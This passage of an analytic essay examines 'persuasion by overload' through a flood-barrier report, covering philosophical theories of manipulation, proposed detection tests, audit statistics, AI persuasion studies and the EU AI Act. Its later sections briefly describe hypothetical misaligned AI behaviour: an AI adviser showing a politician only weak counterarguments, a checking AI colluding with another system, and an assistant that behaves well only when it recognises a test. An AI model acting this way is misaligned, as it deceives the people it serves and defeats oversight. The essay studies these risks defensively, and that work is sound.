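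Other philosophers think manipulation can consist of pressure, which means attaching a bad consequence to refusing. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient takes a drug because the doctor would be upset if he didn't. Neither firm threatens the councillor if she votes no. They make it hard for her to check their arguments, which is different, because she can still refuse without reading another page. The mayor could add pressure by scheduling the vote for the next morning and letting it be known that anyone who asks for a delay will get the blame for the next flood.

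### What the persuader cares about

Gorin himself proposes that manipulation fails to track reasons. *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, contrasts a manipulator with someone who sincerely tries to persuade by reasoning. If the sincere persuader realises halfway through that his argument is unsound, he will usually stop, even if the listener hasn't noticed the flaw, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons, while a manipulator only wants her to be convinced.

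Suppose each firm discovers on the night before the vote that somebody entered the river's flow in the wrong units at step 31. The thorough firm phones the council, while the crafty firm says nothing because it calculates that the councillor has a 10% chance of checking that step.

Gorin divides manipulators into three types, and the crafty firm could belong to any of them. It may think the barrier is a bad idea and want the contract anyway. It may think the barrier is a good idea but not care, and would have written the same 400 pages for a bad one. Or it may sincerely want to save the town from flooding and have chosen bulk because it doubts councillors can follow the real reasons. Gorin calls this last type paternalistic. In all three cases the firm chose the pages for their effect. If the councillor votes for something she has good reason to support, Gorin would call it partly luck.

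This standard may be too demanding, because many honest advocates care mainly about winning. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses a similar view, that someone manipulates if he doesn't care whether the change he wants is reasonable for the other person. Klenk's counterexample is a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer can do this without manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past.

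Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence in choosing a method. A manipulator doesn't choose his method for its ability to help the other person act on reasons she recognises. He may still use good reasons, but only because they happen to work.

The thorough firm passes this test. The staff in Dunedin also pass if Bill Acklin was right that the agenda contained more detail because some councillors had asked for it. The crafty firm fails because it chose 400 pages over 40 for the opposite of the reason Klenk requires.

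A third firm sends everybody 400 pages because its template has 400 pages, and nobody there has ever wondered whether councillors can read them. It isn't trying to trick anyone, so on Noggle's account it isn't manipulative. Klenk would probably say it is, since he allows for unintentional manipulation by people who are too intent on getting their way to care how they do it. The councillor has much the same complaint against this firm as against the crafty one, because neither made any effort to ensure she could follow the argument.

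Klenk also requires that the method actually reveal reasons to the person it influences, and he counts a failure of either condition as manipulation. He bases this requirement on an imagined case in which someone can influence Mr Spock of *Star Trek* only by sending written proofs. Spock can follow any proof, so the method always reveals reasons to him. A 400-page proof would therefore meet the requirement with Spock, but it might not with the councillor. Read strictly, the requirement would make even the thorough firm manipulative if its report helped her less than a short one would have. That fits badly with Klenk's claim that manipulation depends only on how the influencer chooses his means.

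In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes manipulation as always careless but only sometimes hidden, so on his view the councillor can be manipulated even though the pile of paper is in plain sight. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains how the theory can apply to organisations. The theory considers the function something serves, and a website's design can serve to steer its users even if nobody intended that. A consultancy might likewise keep the report formats that win votes and drop the others, until it sends everyone 400 pages even though nobody decided to overwhelm councillors.

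Sometimes no organisation is to blame. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an environment hostile if it exploits people's cognitive weaknesses, whether or not anyone meant it to. He stresses that even a sensible person can't get rid of some of these weaknesses, because they come from having to think in limited time. The stream of posts on the councillor's phone might be hostile in this sense. It could leave her too sure that the river is rising, although she couldn't name anyone who had manipulated her.

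### Changing the case

Variations on the case help to separate what the consultants did from what happened to the councillor.

Suppose a mathematician publishes a 400-page proof because nobody knows a shorter one. A colleague checks 40 pages, finds no mistakes and becomes much surer of the theorem than those pages justify. He is overconfident in the same way as the councillor, but it would be absurd to accuse the mathematician of manipulating him. She would be partly to blame for his overconfidence only if she could easily have told readers which steps matter most and didn't.

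The mathematician also knows that most of her readers can't check the proof, so knowing that a listener can't check isn't enough to make a persuader a manipulator. What he does with that knowledge matters. If the councillor had one hour instead of four, the thorough firm would shorten its report or mark the most important pages. The crafty firm would gladly leave its report as it was, because she would check even less of it. If she had a month and a team of auditors, the crafty firm would no longer have a reason to add the 360 pages.

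Suppose the thorough firm offers to postpone the vote for a week, and the councillor says she has seen enough. With six more evenings she could have checked 70 of the 100 claims instead of ten, which would have raised her chance of finding a single flaw from 10% to 70%. She may have had better things to do, and deciding how to spend her week is an exercise of her rational agency. She is still too confident, but much of the responsibility is now hers. An offer of one more evening would matter far less, because it would raise her chance only to 20%, so the crafty firm could make that offer for appearances with little risk.

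Finally, suppose the barrier is a good idea. This barely changes Gorin's or Klenk's verdict on the crafty firm, since both look at how it chose to persuade her. Noggle's verdict is less certain, because a firm that believes in the barrier may think it is giving her a true belief. On his view, whether it tricked her then depends on whether it wanted her to be surer than the evidence allowed or to overlook something important.

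| Case | Bypassing, read loosely | Trickery (Noggle) | Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician with a long proof | yes | no | no | no |
| Thorough firm, and she declines an extra week | yes | no | no | no |
| Firm that always uses its 400-page template | yes | no | probably | probably |
| Crafty firm, bad barrier | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crafty firm, good barrier | yes | depends on its aim | yes | yes |

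Each "yes" means the case counts as manipulation under that theory. The answer under the loose bypassing view is the same in every row because the listener is equally overconfident in each. Under the other theories, the answer changes with the persuader's attitude. Much of the disagreement about overload is therefore about whether "manipulation" should describe what happens to a listener or how a speaker treats her. Both firms' reports meet the four conditions for overload persuasion, but under most of these theories only the crafty firm is a manipulator.

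A true conclusion might make the influence less harmful without making it respectful. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually doesn't undermine autonomy, because the target still makes her own choice. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that someone with false beliefs about how to achieve her aims is less able to achieve them. That reply is weaker when the councillor's belief is true and she gets the flood protection she wanted. But if a resident asks why the barrier is worth $9 million, she still can't explain her vote except by pointing to the report.

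Gorin considers an exception for manipulating people who can't respond to reasons, such as a drunk man who is manipulated into handing over his gun. The crafty firm can't use this exception to excuse manipulating the councillor. She couldn't assess 400 pages in an evening, but she could have assessed 40, so the firm created her inability.

### Whether there is a line to draw

A more sceptical view is that none of these theories can succeed, because the everyday idea of manipulation is incoherent. The question has come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers want to build a system that gives people good advice without manipulating them, so they need to tell advice from manipulation.

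The sceptic starts with how people ordinarily think about free will. If the crafty firm tricks the councillor into voting yes, people trace the vote past her decision to the firm's and say it was really the firm's doing. If she takes a friend's good advice, they stop at her decision. This treats a free decision as one with no causes. But her decisions always have causes, including what her friend said, so tracing them back can't explain why the friend's influence counts as advice and the firm's as manipulation.

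On this view, the choice between "informed" and "manipulated" mostly expresses approval or disapproval. Residents who wanted the barrier will say the report informed the councillor, and residents of the next village will say it manipulated her.

The distinction is hard to repair. If we compare what the councillor believes after reading the report with what she would have believed if nobody had told her anything, a friend who tells her a plain fact has influenced her as surely as the firm has. A rule that an adviser must not care what she ends up believing would exclude anyone who explains a difficult idea well, because doing so requires caring whether the listener understands it.

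A more promising baseline is what the listener would conclude with unlimited time to think. One objection is that this may not always be well defined, since people might reflect their way to very different values, or go mad. That is a serious problem for questions about what a town should care about, but much less so for whether a step in the argument used the right units, which a team of auditors would settle in a month.

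Critics of the sceptical argument have replied that one can describe manipulation without mentioning free will. For example, a speaker might, for his own ends, tell a listener falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give her mistaken beliefs, which she then acts on in a way that serves him. This description covers much deception and selective evidence. It would also cover overload if it included true statements that predictably make her too confident.

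But a definition like this has to refer to the truth as well as to how the speaker behaves. A sincere conspiracy theorist may notice where his listener is confused and work hard to clear it up, just as a good teacher would, so the difference between them is that the theorist's claims are wrong.

Another reply is that an idea can be useful even if the picture that comes with it is confused. Temperature is useful to people who can't follow every molecule, and perhaps agency is similarly useful to people who can't predict each other perfectly. The sceptic can accept this general point but answer that it doesn't yet separate advice from manipulation. If someone brainwashed the councillor into loving flood barriers, she might pursue them ingeniously and seem as much an agent as before.

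It may also help to separate a person's plans from her basic values. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes her plan to go there, but not her basic values. The hardest cases for a definition arise when a speaker changes what someone values, because it is unclear what would count as getting that right. Overload persuasion usually concerns plans. The councillor still wanted to protect the town at a reasonable cost when she closed the report, just as she had before opening it.

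The sceptical argument weakens the claim that overload bypasses rational agency, because that claim relies on a clear difference between influence that goes through a person's reasoning and influence that goes around it. It does much less to weaken the claim that the councillor became more confident than her checks justified, since one can compare her confidence with the evidence without deciding whether her will is free. For most of the theories, whether the firm also manipulated her depends on why it sent 400 pages, and she can't learn that from the pages.

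## How persuasion by overload could be detected

The councillor can't tell from a 400-page report why the consultants sent it, and fact-checking won't show her whether it overloaded her. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence, and she might still be 90% sure of the recommendation when her ten checks justified only 60%. To detect that excess confidence, a tester has to change the report, or how she reads it, and see what happens to her confidence.

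| Test | What the tester compares | Result that suggests overload | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-down | The same content with little time and with plenty | People with more time end up less confident | Researchers have tried a version that also cut the content |
| Substitution | Sound and flawed arguments in the parts people don't check | The flawed ones persuade just as well | Psychologists have run related experiments |
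| Opposite side | Equally long cases for and against | Each persuades the people who read it | Proposal |
| Compression | The full case and the few claims it depends on | The full case persuades far more | Proposal |
| Restatement | The listener's explanation and the persuader's reasons | She can't say what changed her mind | Proposal |

### More time, or less to read

Suppose 100 residents read the flood report in one evening and another 100 get a month. If the evening readers end up 90% confident on average and the others 65%, shortage of time seems to account for the 25-point difference. But people also forget things in a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months after AI had tried to persuade them, most of the effect had worn off. A third group should therefore read the report in one evening and give its opinion a month later. If that group is still at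 90%, forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

The slow-down test misses overload that persists even with extra time. If one step in a chain of 1,000 is wrong, a resident who checks ten new steps on each of 30 evenings has only a 30% chance of finding it. Residents who don't find it may become even more confident in the argument, because all 300 steps they checked were correct.

Shortening the messages is easier than giving people a month to check them, but it also changes their content. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI persuader to human length and speed, it made about a third as many claims, so their result can't separate the effect of time from the effect of hearing fewer claims.

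### Swapping in flawed arguments

In the substitution test, some residents read the sound report and others read a version with flaws in the parts people rarely check. If both versions take readers from 50% to 90%, the quality of those parts made no difference. If the flawed version takes readers only to 65%, those readers noticed more than their deliberate checks would suggest.

The flaws have to be on pages that people skim. If nobody opens the page a flaw is on, the two versions will be equally persuasive to any reader. The flaws also can't be so obvious that skimmers notice them, or so subtle that even careful readers miss them. One solution is to use only flaws that most people catch when they have plenty of time.

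Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's 1981 experiment with strong and weak arguments worked in a similar way, but it varied how much the issue mattered to readers, not whether they had too much to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how much people's opinions changed. This looks like a failed substitution test, but nobody swapped the claims, and the persuaders who made more inaccurate claims may have differed in other ways.

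A council couldn't run this test before a real vote, because some councillors would be voting on a false report.

### Arguing the other side

A tester could also ask the consultants for 400 pages against the barrier and give those pages to a similar group of residents. Suppose the case for the barrier moves its readers from 50% to 90%, and the case against moves its readers from 50% to 10%. The consultants can then persuade people of either answer, so their success in persuading someone is very weak evidence that they are right.

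Consultants who want the barrier have a reason to write a weak case against it. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser tells him that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. When he asks for the evidence against this, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments available, which makes the accusation look stronger. It would be better to get the opposing case from a rival firm that earns a bonus for every reader it persuades.

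Honest persuaders can fail this test too. Some questions are close enough that someone could write 400 good pages on each side, and a skilled writer can make a weak case look strong. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters don't show whether the AI could have been equally persuasive on the other side, because the debaters voted for the policy stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other persuaders argued for those same stances.

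### Asking what the conclusion depends on

In the compression test, the councillor asks the consultants to name the five claims their recommendation depends on. She can check all five in an evening. If they are correct and leave her 60% confident in the recommendation, while colleagues who read the full report are 90% confident, the other 30 points came from the rest of the report.

Those pages may have justified the 30 points, though. Suppose the barrier costs $9 million and the report lists 100 separate benefits worth $150,000 each. The benefits total $15 million, but any five total only $750,000, so a good case looks weak when shortened. A chain of 100 calculations can't be cut to five either, because it needs every step. If an argument fails the compression test, the councillor at least knows it is one of these two kinds. She should trust the chain less, because one wrong step can change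 its result.

Consultants asked to list the claims their recommendation depends on may leave out the shakiest one. The client can discourage this by having them state in writing that nothing else in the report could change the recommendation. If someone later finds an unlisted claim that does change it, the consultants will have to explain why they left it out.

### Asking the listener to explain

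Jones and Bergen, following earlier philosophers, write that someone persuaded rationally understands how and why she changed her mind, while a manipulated person who thinks back over her decision can't understand her own motivations. A tester could therefore ask the councillor a week later, without the report in front of her, why she supports the barrier. She might say that the last two floods cost the town more than the barrier would, which is a reason other people can examine. If she instead says there were 400 pages of evidence, the report's length probably persuaded her.

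But people forget good reasons and make up plausible ones afterwards. A persuader can also help overloaded listeners pass the test by ending with three memorable sentences. The tester can make the question harder by asking the councillor how confident she would be if all her reasons turned out to be false. If she would be just as confident, those reasons aren't what persuaded her.

### What random audits can establish

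Auditors can't detect overload by checking a random sample of claims, but they can estimate how accurate the persuader is, which affects how confident a listener should be. If a share p of a very large number of claims is flawed, the chance that n random checks all come up clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a given flaw rate with 95% confidence, an auditor needs enough clean checks to bring this down to 5%. For small flaw rates, that takes roughly 3/p checks. The councillor, who manages ten checks in four hours, would need this long:

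| What the auditor wants | Checks needed | Hours at the councillor's pace |
|---|---|---|
| To rule out a flaw rate of 26% | 10 | 4 |
| To rule out a flaw rate of 5% | 59 | 24 |
| To rule out a flaw rate of 1% | 299 | 120 |
| A 95% chance of finding one flaw in 1,000 steps | 950 | 380 |

"95% confidence" means that if 5% of the claims were flawed, 59 clean checks in a row would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean the auditor should be 95% sure the flaw rate is below 5%, since that also depends on what she knew beforehand.

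Checking 59 randomly chosen claims and finding no errors is reassuring if the claims describe separate benefits. But if the argument is a chain of 1,000 steps with a single fatal flaw, checking 59 steps has only a 5.9% chance of finding it.

These figures also assume that checking a flawed step always exposes the flaw. If it does so only half the time, ruling out a 5% flaw rate takes 119 clean checks. An auditor looking for a single flaw could check all 1,000 steps and still have only a 50% chance of finding it.

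Audits are more practical for AI systems than for single reports, because one auditor can sample claims from thousands of conversations and publish the result. But the sampled conversations have to use the same instructions as the conversations the audit is meant to cover. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o became much less accurate when researchers told it to use a lot of facts. Under that instruction, 38% of its claims were inaccurate, so an auditor who checked seven at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding an inaccurate claim. An audit under the old instructions would have made the system look much more reliable.

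### Instructions, incentives and training

A tester can also examine the persuader. If a manager at the consulting firm told staff by email to add pages until councillors gave up, the tester could learn what the firm was doing from that email, without running an experiment.

A tester can change an AI system's instructions and count the claims it makes under each version. If a system makes 10 claims about flood barriers when asked to inform people and 40 when asked to persuade them, the goal of persuasion accounts for the extra 30. Jones and Bergen similarly define strategic deception as deception that a system produces only under certain instructions or rewards.

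A language model might produce persuasive or deceptive text because its training data contains examples, because its developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because a user asked for it. A user's request is easy to find if the tester can see the prompt. Rewards appear in the developer's training records, which outsiders rarely see. The influence of examples in the training data is much harder to trace.

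Rewards deserve the most attention because they can produce overload without anyone planning it. If longer lists of claims persuade more people, a system rewarded for persuading will learn to make longer lists. Developers can get feedback on persuasiveness cheaply from clicks or from other language models, whose judgements match people's fairly well. Similarly, the AI critics in Google DeepMind's debate experiments wrote more and more because the judge favoured long answers.

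Companies also reward systems for things that only indirectly encourage them to make more arguments. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose makers designed it to maximise the number of turns in a conversation. By the company's count, it averaged 23 turns per session, while people texting each other averaged nine. More turns give a system more opportunities to make claims, but these figures don't show that Xiaoice used the extra turns to persuade anyone.

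A developer could count claims per conversation throughout training. If the count keeps rising while the number of independent sources behind the claims stays the same, the system is probably learning to pad its arguments.

This kind of evidence is more useful for detecting manipulation than for detecting overload. The thorough firm's emails would show only that it wanted to be helpful, but its 400 pages could still leave the councillor too confident.

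### Whether manipulation evaluations count claims

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, does not include the volume of arguments among its warning signs of manipulation. The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had covertly instructed to steer them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. A control group read one-sided flip cards.

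An AI judge then searched the model's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions.

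Both versions of the model changed people's beliefs about public policy more than the flip cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. So a model can persuade people even when most of its replies contain none of the eight cues. The number of claims may have helped, but so may having a conversation instead of reading cards.

Persuasion by overload doesn't clearly fit Akbulut and colleagues' definitions of rational persuasion or manipulation. They define rational persuasion as providing relevant facts and sound reasons, and say it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. They define manipulation as getting around someone's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. A flood of true claims provides facts, but it succeeds partly because the listener never scrutinizes most of them.

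Their method could measure the number of claims with little extra work. They score each reply by whether it contains a cue, so replies with one claim and 20 claims can get the same score, but an AI judge could count the claims in the same conversations. The policy study prohibited participants from leaving the browser window because a quick search would have shown that the charities it mentioned were fictitious. This also stopped them from looking up anything the model told them. If the study used real charities and let half the participants search the web, the researchers could see how persuasive the model remained when people could check its claims.

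Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which they counted claims to explain why AI is persuasive, not to decide whether it is manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information, unable to determine what matters most". To measure this overload, researchers would need to know both how many claims each person heard and how many they could have checked.

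### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to influence people. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, or aims to, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

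Suppose an AI system wrote the flood report, and the $9 million barrier would save the town $12 million at best. The councillor's extra confidence then changes her vote from no to yes. If 60% is the right figure, building the barrier costs the town $1.8 million on average, which might count as significant harm. If the barrier could save $30 million, she would vote yes anyway, and the ban would probably not apply even though the report overloaded her just as much.

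It is less clear whether sending too many true statements counts as one of the banned techniques. The European Commission says in its guidelines that manipulative techniques typically exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors", and having one evening before a vote could be a situational factor. The Commission also mentions misdirection, drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest, which might cover burying an awkward admission on page 312. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, and even if people know someone is trying to influence them but can't resist.

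However, the examples given with these definitions include briefly flashed images, background sounds that make people anxious and messages tailored to someone's personal data, but not an excess of accurate information. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the distortion has to go beyond lawful persuasion. It also says the guidelines suggest that a system can appeal to people's emotions without falling under the ban if it is transparent and gives accurate information. A system that sends 400 accurate pages without appealing to emotion would seem to have an even better defence.

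Overload by true statements is therefore probably legal in most cases, though a company that did it deliberately and caused a serious loss would be taking a legal risk. The guidelines don't settle the matter, because the Commission describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

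### Assistants that check for the listener

An AI assistant could check far more of the report than the councillor can. *Artificial Influence* suggests training AI systems to spot false or deceptive language from other AI systems and warn the people reading it. To detect overload by true statements, an assistant would also need to work out which claims share a source, notice what the report leaves out and find the steps that everything else depends on.

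Suppose a chain of 1,000 steps contains one flaw. The assistant reads every step, flags the flawed one 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, which gives about 20 false alarms. If the councillor checks ten of the flagged steps, she will find the flaw a little under half the time, compared with 1% without help. Most of her checks would still go to false alarms, and an assistant that raised 200 of them would overload her again.

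If the assistant checking the report is a copy of the system that wrote it, it may miss the same flaws. It also can't be expected to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because such flaws are too hard for an equally able opponent to find.

The councillor also has to decide whether to trust the assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that a second AI system will expose the first only if it is willing and able to. It might cooperate with the first system or never see what that system told her. Even if the two systems argue in front of her, she may dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary AI mistake or side with whichever system she already trusts more.

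Testing an assistant is easier than checking a report. The councillor, or better a public body acting for every council, could plant 59 flaws in sound documents. If the assistant catches them all, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such flaws. But people can plant only flaws they understand, and the assistant may do worse on kinds nobody has thought of. A dishonest assistant might also recognise the test and behave well only during it.

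### Honest experts who would fail

Suppose a hydrologist writes an honest 400-page report. The councillor is 90% confident in it because she has looked up the hydrologist's earlier forecasts, and nine out of ten were right. That track record justifies her confidence, so this isn't overload persuasion, but the report could still fail all five tests.

Readers who get a month to study the hydrologist's case for the barrier may become less confident because they get lost in the equations. Readers of a version with flaws on the pages they skim will believe it just as firmly, because they trust the hydrologist rather than the pages. The hydrologist could write a convincing case against the barrier, since she knows the best objections to her own view, but she can't reduce her calculations to five claims. If asked why she supports the barrier, the councillor can say only that the hydrologist is usually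 right, which is a good reason but could sound evasive.

False alarms like these would be common if most long reports were honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 long reports overload their readers, and that a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. It will flag 40 reports correctly and 190 wrongly, so more than four in five flagged reports will be honest. If the tester flags only reports that fail two such tests, and the tests make mistakes independently, 32 correct flags and 38 wrong ones remain. But the mistakes probably won't be independent, because long technical arguments by trusted experts tend to fail every such test. In the worst case, the same 190 honest reports fail both.

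A tester can avoid many of these mistakes by asking what the listener knew about the source. If the hydrologist's track record justifies 90% confidence and the councillor is 90% confident, the councillor is not overconfident. This doesn't help with a new consulting firm or AI system, which has no track record.

A council that punished everyone who failed the tests would also change how people write. The honest hydrologist might leave out her caveats to shorten her report, while the crafty firm would keep its 400 pages and add a list of five solid claims and three memorable sentences.
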